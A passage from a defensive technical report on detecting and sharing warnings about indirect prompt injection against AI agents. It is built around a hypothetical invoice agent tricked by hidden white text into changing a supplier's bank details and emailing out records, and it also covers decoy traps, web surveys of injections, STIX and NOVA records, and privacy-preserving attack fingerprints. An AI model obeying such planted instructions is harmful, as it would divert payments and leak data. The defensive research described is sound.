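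Rassul and Rashid tested this on AgentDojo with attacks in English, Kurdish, Arabic and a mix of English and Kurdish. AgentShield raised an alarm in 25.8% to 36.5% of all attempts, depending on the model. These rates are low because the models ignored most of the injections, which left nothing to detect. Among attempts where the agent obeyed the injection, AgentShield caught 117 of 129 with GPT-4o-mini and all 125 with GPT-5-mini. However, the paper also reports no successful attacks on GPT-5-mini, so those 125 probably include attempts in which the agent started to follow the instructions but didn't complete the attack.

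The decoys contributed less than these totals suggest. With GPT-4o-mini, the list of approved values raised 120 alarms and the fake tools raised 15. With GPT-5-mini, the figures were 127 and 59, and with Llama 3.3 the fake tools raised none. The planted credentials never set off an alarm in the standard tests, because the agents had no reason to browse files, but they worked against attacks written to steal credentials. Most of the detection therefore came from the list of approved values, which is essentially a policy rule that a company could use to block the call outright.

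False alarms were tested only with GPT-4o-mini, and none occurred in 485 legitimate runs. These runs were 97 tasks repeated five times each, so they covered less variety than 485 different tasks would. A company that keeps adding suppliers or customers would probably see more false alarms.

Attackers who knew about the traps did no better against the two OpenAI models. Against the two open-weight models, 7 of 41 successful attacks escaped detection. Some escaped because Llama put spaces in a bank account number and the check required an exact match. Rassul and Rashid note that an attack that uses only real tools and approved values will pass every layer.

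Decoys work best where the attacker has to go. *Optional Traps* (Ghifiardi, 2026) tested them against an AI agent trying to steal records from a web service. In a first trial, the agent ignored decoys placed elsewhere on the site because it had already found a real key that someone had exposed. Ghifiardi then ran 60 sessions with a small model, 20 in each of three conditions. The agent stole the records in every session with the real key exposed, and in none where the key was removed or replaced with a fake one. The fake key prevented no more thefts than removing the real key did, but it identified the attacker and triggered the removal of the attacker's access in 19 of 20 sessions.

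The manufacturer could add a fake supplier to its database, with no orders and an unused bank account. An agent would retrieve this record if it downloaded the entire list, but not if it only looked up suppliers on real orders.

### How strongly to respond

A triggered decoy is strong evidence of an attack, but not proof. In another of Ghifiardi's trials, a legitimate agent that already had the correct key found the fake one and used it instead, and the system cut it off. He therefore recommends responses that affect only one agent and are easy to reverse, such as blocking it for 15 minutes. In a separate test of such a block, the attacker lost access within about 300 milliseconds of triggering the alarm, while another client completed all 100 of its requests.

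The mildest AEGIS grade, which slows the agent, would be almost useless for the invoice agent, because an attacker who needs one payment can wait for it. A better first response is to suspend the session and freeze any queued payments. This preserves evidence for investigators and does little harm if the alarm is false, since an invoice due in 30 days can wait an hour for a clerk. The manufacturer can respond the same way to a warning from another company. If the agent has used a planted credential or tried to reach an unlisted address, ending the session and revoking its credentials is reasonable.

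Stopping the agent doesn't undo what it has already done, so staff still have to restore any account number it changed and cancel payments to the new one.

Automatic containment also gives attackers a new way to disrupt operations. If one alarm shuts down all invoice processing, anyone who can email a suspicious document can stop the manufacturer from paying its suppliers. Suspending only the session that read the document limits the damage to one delayed invoice.

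## Describing an injection attack so that others can detect it

Once the manufacturer has suspended the invoice session, its staff can examine the attack and warn other companies, some of which may have received a similar invoice. They could share the attacker's email address, the hidden text or a description of what the agent tried to do. Security teams have long shared such details about conventional attacks. *Indicators of Compromise* (Paine, 2023), a reference document from the Internet Engineering Task Force, reviews how defenders use them to identify, trace and block malicious activity. How much a warning helps depends largely on how easily the attacker can change the detail it describes.

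### What an attack leaves behind

The durations in this table are rough judgements, not measurements.

| Trace | In the invoice case | What the attacker must do to change it | How long a warning stays useful |
|---|---|---|---|
| Text | The injected sentences | Have a language model reword them, in seconds | Hours or days |
| Hiding method | White text on a white background | Pick another known method, in minutes | Months, if the warning covers hidden text in general |
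| Carrier | The PDF file and the sender's address | Save the file again; open a new email account | Hours for the file, days for the address |
| Destination for data | An outside email address | Register a new one, for a few euros at most | Days or weeks |
| Destination for money | The attacker's bank account | Open another account or pay someone for the use of theirs | Weeks |
| Sequence of tool calls | Read the invoice, change an account number, email out records | Find another way to get the money or the data | Years |

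Attackers can reword an injection with almost no effort, and Ma and colleagues found that doing so can get an attack past a text filter. The hiding method is a better clue than the wording, because software can compare the text a person would see on the page with the text it extracts for the agent and flag any difference, regardless of the words used.

A good warning includes both a description of the attack's tool calls and the attacker's email address. The tool calls are the hardest trace for the attacker to vary, because stealing the payment requires some call that changes where the money goes. But other companies' agents have different tools, so the manufacturer has to describe the calls in general terms, such as "changes a payee's bank details after reading an outside document". That description also fits a supplier's genuine change of bank. The email address will almost never turn up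 in legitimate work, so a company can block it safely, though the block may only be useful for a week.

### Injections on the open web

Several groups searched for injections on public web pages in 2026. Google searched Common Crawl, an archive that adds two to three billion pages a month, for popular injection phrases. Its Gemini model then sorted the matches by intent, and people checked the results. Most of the injections were pranks, attempts to promote a business, attempts to keep AI agents away, or harmless guidance for AI summaries. A few were crude attempts to steal data or delete files. Google gave no totals but reported that the malicious category grew by 32% between November 2025 and February 2026.

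The largest count comes from *Indirect Prompt Injection in the Wild* (Khodayari, Acharya and Zhang, 2026), which covers about half of Common Crawl's October 2025 archive, or 1.2 billion web addresses. The researchers searched for 3,963 phrases and reviewed all 27,860 matches. Fewer than half, 12,075, were real injections. The others included tutorials and news articles quoting the phrases. The real injections were on 9,676 pages, about eight in every million, across only 285 hosts. Results from Censys and Shodan, two search engines for internet-connected machines, brought the total to 15,387 injections.

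Khodayari and colleagues sorted these by apparent aim, and some count under more than one:

| Apparent aim | Injections |
|---|---|
| Disrupt AI systems, mostly by making them output nonsense | 8,894 |
| Restrict the use of personal information or copyrighted text | 4,093 |
| Make bots reveal themselves | 3,096 |
| Override the model's task, for no clear purpose | 2,632 |
| Promote a product, a website or a job candidate | 1,521 |
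| Obtain secrets | 13 |

Site operators had written 78% of them. Much of this looks like a dispute between website owners and the companies that scrape their pages, and very little looks like theft.

Palo Alto Networks was one of two security companies that emphasised the more serious cases. *Fooling AI Agents*, from its research arm Unit 42, describes 12 cases and 22 techniques from the company's own monitoring data. The most common aims were irrelevant output (28.6%), data destruction (14.2%) and getting past AI content moderation (9.5%), but the report doesn't give the number of pages behind these percentages. In one case, a page advertising "military glasses" contained 24 injection attempts meant to make an AI reviewer approve the scam. Unit 42 knew of no confirmed case of this working against a deployed reviewer.

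In *10 Indirect Prompt Injection Payloads Caught in the Wild*, Sewani of Forcepoint started from four common phrases and analysed ten live pages. One told agents to send $5,000 through PayPal. Another told them to credit the site's author and keep inserting the word "cows". Sewani takes the same template appearing on several sites as a sign of organised tooling, but people copying a popular joke or an anti-scraping line would produce the same pattern. The most common template in Khodayari and colleagues' data, found on 373 hosts, only asks for random numbers.

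Few of these injections would work well. Khodayari and colleagues tested 100 of them on 13 models that were summarising the pages. When software first converted the pages to plain text, the models followed the injected instructions 3.9% of the time, and small models did so 8% of the time. With the original HTML, the overall rate was 1.1%, partly because long pages exceeded some models' input limits. Converting a page to plain text also removes the formatting that shows a passage was hidden, so a company that wants to use hiding as an indicator should check for it before the conversion.

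These searches probably understate the danger to the invoice agent. They don't cover email, and searching for known phrases misses unfamiliar wording. A website can also show an injection only to AI agents and give an ordinary page to the archive's crawler.

For the same reasons, the web data may make simple indicators look better than they are. Khodayari and colleagues' search could find only injections that used known phrases, and a site owner who wants to annoy scrapers has little reason to avoid those phrases. So although 54 templates account for 95% of the injections they found, this doesn't show that a short list of phrases would catch nearly all injections. The pages also last a long time. Of those with an archived copy from a year earlier, 66% already had an injection, whereas a thief whose address was on a blocklist would move sooner.

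A list of addresses also gives little indication of how dangerous each one is. Unit 42's list of indicators includes an article about accessibility settings because its code contains an instruction for AI models to print the word "cabbage" five million times. Forcepoint's findings lost their context when someone entered them in AlienVault, a service for exchanging indicators. OffSeq's *Indirect Prompt Injection in the Wild* (2026) reproduces the entry as five domain names with blank descriptions. A subscriber can't tell from those fields that one page contains a request for $5,000 and another a request to credit a blogger.

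### Which stages of an attack are visible, and to whom

*The Promptware Kill Chain* (Brodt, Feldman and colleagues, 2026) divides injection attacks into seven stages, adapting a model that security teams use for conventional intrusions. It applies these stages to 36 attacks from 2023 to early 2026, some of them researchers' demonstrations and others real incidents.

| Stage | What happens | Attacks out of 36 | What to look for | Who can usually see it |
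|---|---|---|---|---|
| Initial access | Hostile text enters the model's input | 36 | The document, its sender and any hidden text | The company running the agent; the mail or web host |
| Privilege escalation | The text gets the model to ignore its restrictions | 33 | Wording in the input; responses the model would normally refuse to give | The company, if it keeps prompts; the model provider |
| Reconnaissance | The model finds out which tools and data are available | 1 | Unusual searches and file listings | The company running the agent |
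| Persistence | The text stays in a mailbox, file or memory | 17 | Stored documents and memory entries | Whoever hosts the storage |
| Command and control | The agent keeps fetching new instructions from the attacker | 2 | Repeated requests to the same page | Whoever runs the agent's network connection |
| Lateral movement | The attack spreads to other agents, programs or people | 11 | Outgoing messages that repeat incoming text | The company; the mail provider; recipients |
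| Actions on objective | The agent leaks data, moves money or runs code | 36 | Tool calls and their results | The company; the bank or service that receives the call |

At least 21 of the attacks went through four or five stages, and none went through more. Only initial access and actions on objective appear in all 36, so the manufacturer should take the most care to record the documents its agent reads and the calls it makes. The stages in between may not happen. As Brodt and colleagues point out, an attacker doesn't need to overcome a model's restrictions to make it do something it would do anyway. Updating a supplier's bank details is routine work for the invoice agent, so a filter that looks for attempts to break the model's safety rules might find nothing in the poisoned invoice.

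The manufacturer runs the agent itself, so it can see much more than a company that uses an agent in a supplier's cloud. Security Arsenal gives the example of Rovo, Atlassian's AI assistant. If an injection makes Rovo leak data, the data leaves from Atlassian's servers, so the customer's network monitoring can't detect it. The customer can still check Atlassian's audit logs, scan the documents its staff upload and watch for people clicking on links that the agent produced. Some warnings about hosted agents will therefore have to come from the supplier.

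### Ways of recording an attack

Security researcher Thomas Roccia proposed treating prompts as evidence, like malicious files or addresses. He calls them Indicators of Prompt Compromise. His definition, which Anvilogic quotes, includes any pattern in a prompt that suggests someone is exploiting or misusing a model. dogesec, which makes threat-intelligence software, lists his four categories: prompt manipulation, abuse of legitimate functions, suspicious patterns and abnormal outputs. The poisoned invoice belongs under prompt manipulation because it gives the agent orders, and arguably under suspicious patterns because the orders are hidden. The categories help people sort reports, but software can't use them to detect the next attack.

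Roccia also developed NOVA, a rule format for detecting hostile prompts. A NOVA rule can combine up to three checks. One looks for particular words or character patterns, another measures how close the text is in meaning to an example sentence, and the third asks a language model a question about the text. The rule's author decides which checks must succeed. A reworded attack may avoid the listed words but still be close in meaning to the example. Other programs can also use the rules. Docs.rs' *skill-veil-core 0.2.0*, for example, describes a scanner that loads the public collection of NOVA rules alongside its own.

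Someone can write a NOVA rule without seeing the original attack. When Anthropic reported on misuse of its models without publishing the prompts, a post in the AI Incident Database suggested inferring what the attackers might have typed and writing rules from that. How well such a rule works depends on how good the guess is. In NOVA's last check, the model that answers the question has to read the hostile text and might obey it. dogesec's articles don't report how many attacks NOVA rules catch or how many harmless documents they flag.

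STIX 2.1 (Structured Threat Information Expression) is a standard format for sending threat intelligence between organisations' software. It separates observed facts, such as an address, from indicators, which contain a pattern to search for and the reporter's confidence in it. STIX has no standard object for a prompt, so dogesec defined one. Its first version searched for a prompt's exact text. In a later article, dogesec concluded that this fails when an attacker paraphrases the prompt, and put a NOVA rule inside the STIX indicator instead. The recipient then needs software that can run NOVA rules and recognises the new object.

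Converting records between formats can also introduce errors. dogesec takes its prompts from PromptIntel, a database Roccia developed, and copies each prompt's average user rating into the STIX confidence field. dogesec's own sample has no ratings and an average of zero, so its confidence would also be zero, as if the reporter didn't believe it.

MITRE, an American nonprofit research organisation, publishes ATLAS, a catalogue of attacks on AI systems. Each technique has a number, and indirect prompt injection is AML.T0051.001. If two companies describe similar attacks in different words, their software can use the number to group the reports. But the number covers all indirect injection, so it is too broad to use for searching a mailbox for a particular attack.

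A CVE (Common Vulnerabilities and Exposures) entry identifies a flaw in a particular product. For example, CVE-2025-32711 is EchoLeak, a flaw in Microsoft 365 Copilot that became public in June 2025. An attacker could send a crafted email to a user, and when Copilot later processed the mailbox, it could leak files from OneDrive, SharePoint and Teams without the user clicking on anything. Hive Security reports a severity score of 9.3 out of 10. Copilot's customers could see from the entry which product had the flaw, and Microsoft fixed it on its own servers.

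The invoice attack doesn't fit this system well. The manufacturer built the agent for its own use, so there is no product for other companies to update, and the underlying weakness is common to language models.

The most useful formats for an attack with no patch and no fixed wording are NOVA rules for its text and descriptions of tool calls for its behaviour. STIX can carry both, and an ATLAS ID helps recipients classify them. CVE entries are still the right format when a flaw in a specific product makes the attack possible, as in EchoLeak.

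### A record of the poisoned invoice

The record below follows STIX's structure but simplifies the notation and uses short names instead of the long identifiers that STIX requires. In this example, the agent was working under the tool-call policy described earlier, which held the account change for a clerk to review and blocked the email.

```
identity: reporter
    name            Example Manufacturer

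ai-prompt: injected-text              (custom object)
    value           "[PLACEHOLDER: tells an AI agent to change a supplier's
                     account number and email out the supplier list]"

indicator: wording
    labels          iopc.prompt_manipulation, iopc.suspicious_patterns
    confidence      60
    valid           1 December 2026 to 1 June 2027
    pattern_type    nova
    pattern
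        rule InvoiceInstructsAgent
        {
            meta:
                description = "Invoice that gives orders to an AI agent"
                severity = "high"
            keywords:
                $account = "account number"
                $iban = "IBAN"
            semantics:
                $redirect = "change the supplier's bank details" (0.5)
                $leak = "send out the list of suppliers" (0.5)
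            llm:
                $orders = "Does this invoice tell software to do
                           anything besides pay it?" (0.2)
            condition:
                (keywords.$account or keywords.$iban) and
                (semantics.$redirect or semantics.$leak) and
                llm.$orders
        }

indicator: data-destination
    confidence      95
    valid           1 to 31 December 2026
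    pattern_type    stix
    pattern         [email-addr:value = 'collector@attacker.example']

indicator: money-destination
    confidence      95
    valid           1 December 2026 to 1 March 2027
    pattern_type    stix
    pattern         [bank-account:iban = 'PLACEHOLDER']   (custom object)

indicator: tool-calls
    confidence      70
    valid           from 1 December 2026, no end date
    pattern_type    tool-sequence         (custom type)
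    pattern         In one session, the agent
                      reads a document from outside,
                      tries to change a payee's account number, and
                      tries to email records to an address not on file.

attack-pattern: technique
    name            LLM Prompt Injection: Indirect
    external_id     AML.T0051.001         (MITRE ATLAS)

note: circumstances
    about           injected-text
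    content         PDF invoice, emailed in the name of a real supplier.
                    White text on a white background. A clerk rejected the
                    account change. Policy refused the email. No loss.

relationships
    wording             indicates   technique
    data-destination    indicates   technique
    money-destination   indicates   technique
    tool-calls          indicates   technique
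```

The end dates are based on how quickly the attacker can change each detail, so a recipient's blocklist won't fill up with dead addresses. The record leaves out a hash of the PDF because the attacker probably makes a separate invoice for each target, so no two files would match.

The tool-call indicator includes attempts as well as completed calls, because a refused call may be the only sign that an injection took control of the model. Including attempts also lets a company that lost nothing warn one with weaker controls. Recipients must translate the description into their own tool names before their software can use it.

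The NOVA rule is untested, and its thresholds for how close in meaning a text must be to the example need checking against real invoices. It would probably flag some genuine invoices that announce a new bank account. Those false alarms would add little work for the manufacturer, since a clerk has to phone the supplier anyway.

The placeholder may be the hardest part to replace with real text. Other companies could test their filters against the attacker's exact words, but those words arrived in a document that also contains a supplier's prices and order details, which the manufacturer may have no right to share.

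## Sharing attack fingerprints without sharing prompts

The manufacturer could warn other companies without sending them the invoice's text. It could share a fingerprint, a short code that they can compare with codes computed from their own documents. Large software companies also need to share warnings between their own services without sharing prompts. Microsoft runs separate AI services for businesses, consumers and programmers, and privacy rules can stop one service from passing a user's prompt to another, even after a filter has flagged the prompt as an attack. Filters also make mistakes, so a flagged prompt may be an ordinary person's question about an illness or a debt.

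A useful fingerprint has to match reworded versions of an attack without revealing the original text. The simpler fingerprinting methods fail to meet one or both of these requirements.

### Hashes and embeddings

An ordinary hash changes completely when a single word of the message changes, so it won't match a reworded version. It also hides less than it seems to, because anyone who guesses the text can hash the guess and compare the two hashes.

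SimHash gives similar codes to texts that share many words. The software turns each word into a string of bits, then sets each bit of the final code to the most common value at that position. Replacing one word usually changes few bits of the code, but a full paraphrase shares few words with the original, so its code may be very different. SimHash isn't reliably private either. *Locality-Sensitive Hashing Does Not Guarantee Privacy!* (2023) presents several attacks on FLoC, an advertising system that Google has since dropped, including a way to construct inputs that produce a chosen SimHash.

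An embedding is a list of hundreds or thousands of numbers that a model computes to represent a text's meaning. Paraphrases get similar embeddings, which solves the matching problem. However, *Text Embeddings Reveal (Almost) As Much As Text* (Morris et al., 2023) showed that an attacker can turn the numbers back into text, which many companies had for years assumed was impossible. In the paper's attack, Vec2Text, one model makes a first guess at the text. The software computes the embedding of that guess, and a second model uses the difference between it and the target embedding to correct the guess. These corrections repeat, up to 50 times in the strongest tests.

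*Rethinking the Privacy of Text Embeddings* (Seputis, Li and colleagues, 2025) repeated the experiments and recovered 94% of 32-token passages (roughly 25 words) exactly. Exact recovery depends heavily on length, and fell to 8% for passages of about 81 tokens with a different embedding model. The attack also recovered 36% of easy passwords and 4% of hard ones.

Newer embedding models are still vulnerable. In *How Much Do Modern Embeddings Reveal?* (November 2026), Elaasar and Lopes tried to recover prompts of 60 to 80 characters from embeddings made by OpenAI's text-embedding-3-small. Ignoring capitalization and stray spaces, they recovered 24.5% of general prompts and 47.4% of health-related ones. The health prompts may have been easier because many use stock phrasing, such as asking for the symptoms of an illness.

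According to *Embedding Inference Attack* (2026), all such attacks on text need either access to the embedding model or some leaked pairs of texts and embeddings. This requirement offers little protection in a sharing scheme, because every participant has the embedding model.

### How BinaryShield makes a fingerprint

Gill, Isak and Dressman (2025), in *BinaryShield*, describe a Microsoft system that discards most of an embedding's detail but keeps much of its ability to match paraphrases. When a service flags a prompt, the system first replaces names, account numbers and other personal details with placeholders such as "[PERSON]". This step mainly protects users whose prompts the service flagged by mistake. It can miss some personal details, so the later steps have to protect any that remain.

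The software then computes an embedding of the redacted text and reduces each number to one bit, 1 if it is positive and 0 otherwise. Finally it flips some of the bits at random. Here is an invented example with eight numbers instead of the usual hundreds:

```
embedding      0.31  -0.08   0.02  -0.55   0.17   0.04  -0.21  -0.36
sign bits         1      0      1      0      1      1      0      0
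after flips       1      0      1      0      1      0      0      0
```

The random flips come from randomised response, a survey technique from 1965 for asking embarrassing questions. Each person gives a false answer with a known probability, so no single answer proves anything, but the researcher can still estimate the overall rate.

The service sends the finished fingerprint to the company's other services. Each one computes fingerprints for the prompts in its own logs and counts the positions where each differs from the one it received (the Hamming distance). A small distance suggests a related attack. The services report back only how many matches they found. The design also attaches non-private details, such as which tools the model used, but Gill and colleagues had no public data to test that part.

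### What the random flips do to the distances

The privacy setting, *a*, determines how often the software keeps a bit. In their comparison with SimHash, Gill and colleagues set *a* to 2 and used the smaller of two embedding models, which gives 768 bits.

```
Probability of keeping a bit:
    p = e^a / (e^a + 1) = 7.39 / 8.39 = 0.881

Bits flipped in one fingerprint, on average:
    768 × (1 − p) = 768 × 0.119 ≈ 92

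Distance between two fingerprints of the same vector:
    a bit differs if exactly one of the two copies flipped it
    768 × 2p(1 − p) = 768 × 0.210 ≈ 161

Distance between two independent random vectors:
    768 × 0.5 = 384

Distance between two vectors that differed in h bits before the flips:
    161 + 0.58h
```

The last line shows how the noise narrows the range of distances. Without noise, distances run from 0 for identical vectors to about 384 for unrelated ones. The noise raises the lower end to 161 and makes each distance vary by a dozen or so bits by chance. In one test, Gill and colleagues counted any distance up to 276 as a match, which corresponds to about 198 differing bits before the noise is added.

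A receiving service could recover some of this range by leaving the noise out of its own fingerprints, which never leave its logs. The two fingerprints of an identical vector would then differ by about 92 bits instead of 161, and the sender's fingerprint would still be just as noisy. The service would have to protect its noise-free fingerprints as carefully as the prompts.

The codes are comparable only if everyone uses the same embedding model, because the 50th number in one model's embedding is unrelated to the 50th in another's. If the participants change models, they must recompute their old fingerprints from the original prompts, which some may have deleted.

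### How well it finds reworded attacks

Gill and colleagues took real attack prompts from a public collection and had GPT-4o replace some of the words or paraphrase the whole prompt. They paired the attacks with their variants and added an equal number of pairs of unrelated harmless prompts. The F1 score combines precision, the share of reported matches that are correct, with recall, the share of real matches found.

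With 20 words replaced, BinaryShield scored 0.99 and SimHash 0.96. The gap was much larger for full paraphrases, the case that matters most, where BinaryShield scored 0.94 and SimHash 0.77.

A second test was closer to real use. It mixed the attacks with ordinary chatbot conversations, 100,000 entries in all, and checked whether searching with one version of an attack found the other.

| Where the right prompt ranked | Plain embeddings | BinaryShield |
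|---|---|---|
| First | 85.3% | 79.2% |
| In the top three | 94.7% | 90.8% |
| In the top five | 96.5% | 92.9% |

BinaryShield's accuracy is about six percentage points lower than that of plain embeddings for the top result and less than four points lower for the top five. The gap hardly changed as the log grew from 10,000 entries to 100,000. BinaryShield searched for 968 attacks in 0.38 seconds, 38 times faster than plain embeddings, which took 14.52 seconds. Its fingerprints take up a sixty-fourth of the space of the embeddings, or a thirty-second if the embeddings use the more common 32-bit numbers.

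These were simulations with public data, and the design is for services inside one company or for the customers of one cloud provider. All the prompts were in English, and most were attempts by a user to get a chatbot to break its rules. The poisoned invoice instead hides a few hostile sentences in a long, ordinary document, so an embedding of the whole invoice would mostly reflect the ordinary text. The manufacturer would need to fingerprint the hidden passage alone, and other companies would need to divide their documents into passages of similar size before comparing them.

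### Why a good F1 score still means thousands of false matches

Half of the pairs in the first test were real matches. In a company's logs, almost none are. On paraphrases BinaryShield had a precision of 0.92 and a recall of 0.95, from which its rate of false matches follows:

```
Take 1,000 attack pairs and 1,000 harmless pairs.

Real matches found:         0.95 × 1,000  = 950
All matches reported:       950 / 0.92    ≈ 1,033
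False matches:              1,033 − 950   = 83
Rate among harmless pairs:  83 / 1,000    ≈ 8%

In a log of 100,000 harmless prompts:     ≈ 8,000 false matches
```

If the log also contains ten versions of the attack, the search for a single fingerprint will find nine or ten of them, along with about 8,000 harmless prompts. A service that receives 50 fingerprints a day would have to examine about 400,000 matches.

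The true figure could be higher or lower. Each harmless pair consisted of two ordinary prompts, and an attack may resemble ordinary prompts less than ordinary prompts resemble each other. But Gill and colleagues chose the best threshold on the same data they used to report the scores, which tends to make results look better than they are. They acknowledge that their thresholds may not work for other attacks or organisations.

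False matches are so common because unrelated English prompts share grammar, common words and a general tone, which makes many of their embeddings' signs agree. Two independent random vectors, by contrast, would almost never come within 276 bits of each other, since that is nearly eight standard deviations below the average of 384.

A stricter threshold reduces false matches. To limit them to ten in a log of 100,000, the false-match rate would have to fall from 8% to 0.01%. The search would then miss more of the heavily reworded attacks, but how many more can't be calculated from the published scores.

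The other remedy is ranking, which explains why the second test's results look so much better than this calculation. A service that examines only the five closest entries has five prompts to check, however large its log is. But a ranked search returns results even when nothing matches. Every attack in the test had a counterpart in the log, whereas most real warnings will concern attacks that a given service has never received, and all five results will then be false matches.

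So a service should probably do both, taking the few closest entries and discarding any that are too far away. It still has the full text of its own prompts, so it can then run a slower, more accurate check on what remains, such as the NOVA rules described earlier. An imprecise fingerprint is good enough for a first search that narrows 100,000 prompts to five.

### The formal privacy guarantee

Gill and colleagues say that the random flips give each fingerprint a mathematical privacy guarantee called local differential privacy. A draft guide from NIST (2023) gives the general definition of differential privacy, in which a number called epsilon limits how much one person's data can change the probability of any result.

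```
Pr[result S from data D1] ≤ e^ε × Pr[result S from data D2]

    where D1 and D2 differ in one person's data
```

A small epsilon means an observer learns almost nothing from the result. Here the data is a single prompt and the result is its fingerprint, so the guarantee should hold for any two prompts a user might have typed.

The guarantee is meaningful for a single bit. A published 1 is p / (1 − p) = e² ≈ 7.4 times as likely if the true bit was 1 as if it was 0, so epsilon is 2. But a fingerprint has 768 bits, and privacy losses add up. Two prompts could in principle have opposite signs at every position, which makes the total epsilon 768 × 2 = 1,536. The guarantee then allows a given fingerprint to be e¹⁵³⁶ times as likely under one prompt as under the other. That number has 668 digits, so the guarantee excludes practically nothing.

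For comparison, *How to DP-fy Your Data* (2025), a guide to making private synthetic data, rates a total privacy loss (epsilon) of up to 1 as strong and up to 10 as reasonable. Above 10, it calls the guarantee by itself "vacuous". *The Limits of Differential Privacy* (2020) reports that Apple used an epsilon of 14 in one version of its phone software, and that a co-inventor of differential privacy called values that high pointless.

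More noise doesn't solve the problem. The next table is from a test with 50,000 log entries. The storage figures imply that the larger embedding model in the retrieval tests produced 3,072 bits, so the totals are four times what they would be with 768 bits.

| Setting per bit (*a*) | Bits flipped | Worst-case total | Right prompt ranked first |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 47.5% | 307 | 0% |
| 0.75 | 32% | 2,304 | 14.2% |
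| 1.0 | 27% | 3,072 | 44.1% |
| 1.25 | 22% | 3,840 | 62.4% |
| 1.5 | 18% | 4,608 | 72.6% |
| Plain embeddings, no noise | None | No limit | 86.0% |

At the noisiest setting, the fingerprints are useless for matching, and the total is still 30 times the "reasonable" limit. None of these settings gives both a working search and a meaningful guarantee.

*How to Get Actual Privacy and Utility from Privacy Models* (2025) describes a more lenient version of differential privacy, in which the protection depends on how far apart two inputs are. Under it, two prompts whose sign bits differ in only five places have a reasonable total privacy loss of 10, so an observer would struggle to tell them apart. But the protection disappears quickly as the distance grows. Suppose an observer has narrowed a prompt down to two candidates whose vectors differ in 20 of the 768 bits. The observer can compute both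 vectors and pick the one closer to the fingerprint. This choice is wrong only if at least half of those 20 bits flipped, so it is right more than 99.99% of the time.

Fingerprints therefore offer little protection against someone who already suspects what the prompt was. For example, an employee who suspects that a colleague asked the company's chatbot about a particular disease could test that guess if the redaction left the disease's name in the prompt.

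### Could someone reconstruct the prompt?

A prompt may be hard to reconstruct from its fingerprint even if the privacy guarantee is weak. Gill and colleagues argue that discarding the size of each number and flipping some of the signs makes reconstruction practically impossible, but they didn't test this, and their threat model assumes that the attacker never sees a fingerprint. They also argue that some privacy remains as long as the noisy vector differs from the original. This is true but very weak, because changing one bit out of 768 would meet that condition.

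Some evidence suggests that rounding embeddings makes the original text harder to recover. When Seputis and colleagues rounded each number in an embedding to eight bits, a standard score for how closely Vec2Text's output matched the original fell from 59 to 19 on one dataset, and searches got no worse. BinaryShield keeps only one bit per number, so it discards far more information. But the Vec2Text models in that test were trained on unrounded embeddings, and an attacker who trained on rounded ones might do better.

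This has already happened with another defence. Morris and colleagues found that adding a little random noise to every number in an embedding stopped their attack, but warned that training with noise might restore it. Wang, Cui and colleagues (2026), in *Denoising-Aware Inversion*, built an attack that first estimates and removes the noise. It raised the text-matching score from 0.19 to 0.49 on a scale of 0 to 1, compared with 0.63 without noise. The result doesn't carry over directly to BinaryShield, because they added noise to full embeddings rather than flipping sign bits. It does show that a defence that stops an off-the-shelf attack can fail against one designed for it. An attacker targeting BinaryShield would know the exact flip rate and could produce unlimited training examples.

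Information theory limits what such an attack could recover. When 12% of the bits are wrong, each one conveys at most 0.47 bits of information about the original, so a 768-bit fingerprint conveys at most about 360 bits and a 3,072-bit one about 1,450. English text carries very roughly one bit per character, so the 768-bit fingerprint can't contain a whole page, but it could in principle contain a prompt of 60 to 80 characters, the length that Elaasar and Lopes recovered from ordinary embeddings. An actual attack would recover less than the maximum.

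Repeated releases weaken the protection further. If a service fingerprints the same prompt five times with fresh noise, an observer can take a majority vote at each position and reduce the expected errors from 92 bits to about 11. The service should generate the noise once for each prompt and reuse it.

Until someone publishes a serious attempt to reconstruct prompts from these fingerprints, a company should treat the fingerprints as confidential data, though safer to hold than the prompts. Elaasar and Lopes recommend access controls for stored embeddings, and the same precaution makes sense here. A company can easily restrict access internally. Posting fingerprints on a public feed would be much riskier, since anyone could collect them and take as long as they liked trying to recover the prompts.

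### Other ways to compare without revealing

Amazon researchers have built a system that resembles BinaryShield but looks for unusual activity rather than known attacks. In *PASTRAL*, by Ji, Erdemir and colleagues, a customer's computer turns its command lines (typed instructions to the operating system) into embeddings, adds noise and sends the result to a security provider. With twice the baseline noise, the detection score fell only from 0.99 to 0.97, on a scale where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect.

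PASTRAL's formal guarantee, however, is no stronger than BinaryShield's. It includes a second number, delta, which is roughly the probability that the main guarantee fails. Cautious designs keep delta tiny, but PASTRAL's reported settings range from 0.5 to 1. The system releases two embeddings for each command, which more than doubles delta by the paper's theorem. Delta then exceeds 1 at every reported setting, so the guarantee does not limit what could leak.

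Another approach is private set intersection, a cryptographic protocol that shows two organisations which items are on both of their lists and reveals nothing about the rest. Preuveneers and Joosen, in *Privacy-Preserving Correlation of Cross-Organizational Cyber Threat Intelligence with Private Graph Intersections*, apply the idea to threat intelligence held by different organisations. The protocol suits details that either match or don't, such as the attacker's email address or bank account.

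Matching reworded text requires a "fuzzy" version of private set intersection that also reports near matches. According to *Efficient Fuzzy Private Set Intersection from Secret-shared OPRF* (2026), the overhead of some earlier protocols grew exponentially with the number of dimensions, which rules them out for embeddings with hundreds of dimensions. Sign bits are more promising because they can be compared by Hamming distance, which other research addresses. *Distance-Aware Private Set Intersection* (2021) describes a protocol in which the data exchanged grows more slowly than the length of the vectors.

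Two companies could in principle use such a protocol to compare sign bits without random flips. Matching would improve, and neither company would hand over a fingerprint that the other could study later. But each pair of companies would have to run the protocol together, whereas BinaryShield needs only a broadcast. A dishonest participant could also enter guessed prompts to find out whether the other company holds something similar. And the 8% of false matches would become a privacy problem as well as a nuisance, because the protocol reveals the items that match.

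Federated learning lets organisations train a shared detector without comparing prompts. Each organisation trains a detector on its own data and sends only the detector's parameters to a central server, which averages them. Jayathilaka (2025), in *Privacy-Preserving Prompt Injection Detection for LLMs Using Federated Learning*, tried this with three simulated organisations and a simple classifier. The federated classifier labelled all 102 test prompts correctly, but so did one trained on all the data in one place, which suggests that the test was too easy to show whether federated training reduces accuracy. The whole dataset had only 509 prompts, and the experiment left out the usual protections against extracting private data from the parameters.

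A good federated detector would gradually improve everyone's ability to recognise injections, but it wouldn't alert a company that this week's attack on a competitor is already in its own mailbox.

The manufacturer may not need any of these methods for the poisoned invoice. The attacker wrote the injected sentences, so once someone has cut them out of the PDF and removed the supplier's name, little in them is private. The manufacturer can share them in a readable record, which other companies can check and turn into their own rules. Fingerprints are more useful to a service that flags thousands of prompts a day, where nobody has time to read each one and decide what is safe to send.

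## How organisations exchange warnings, and how much time it saves

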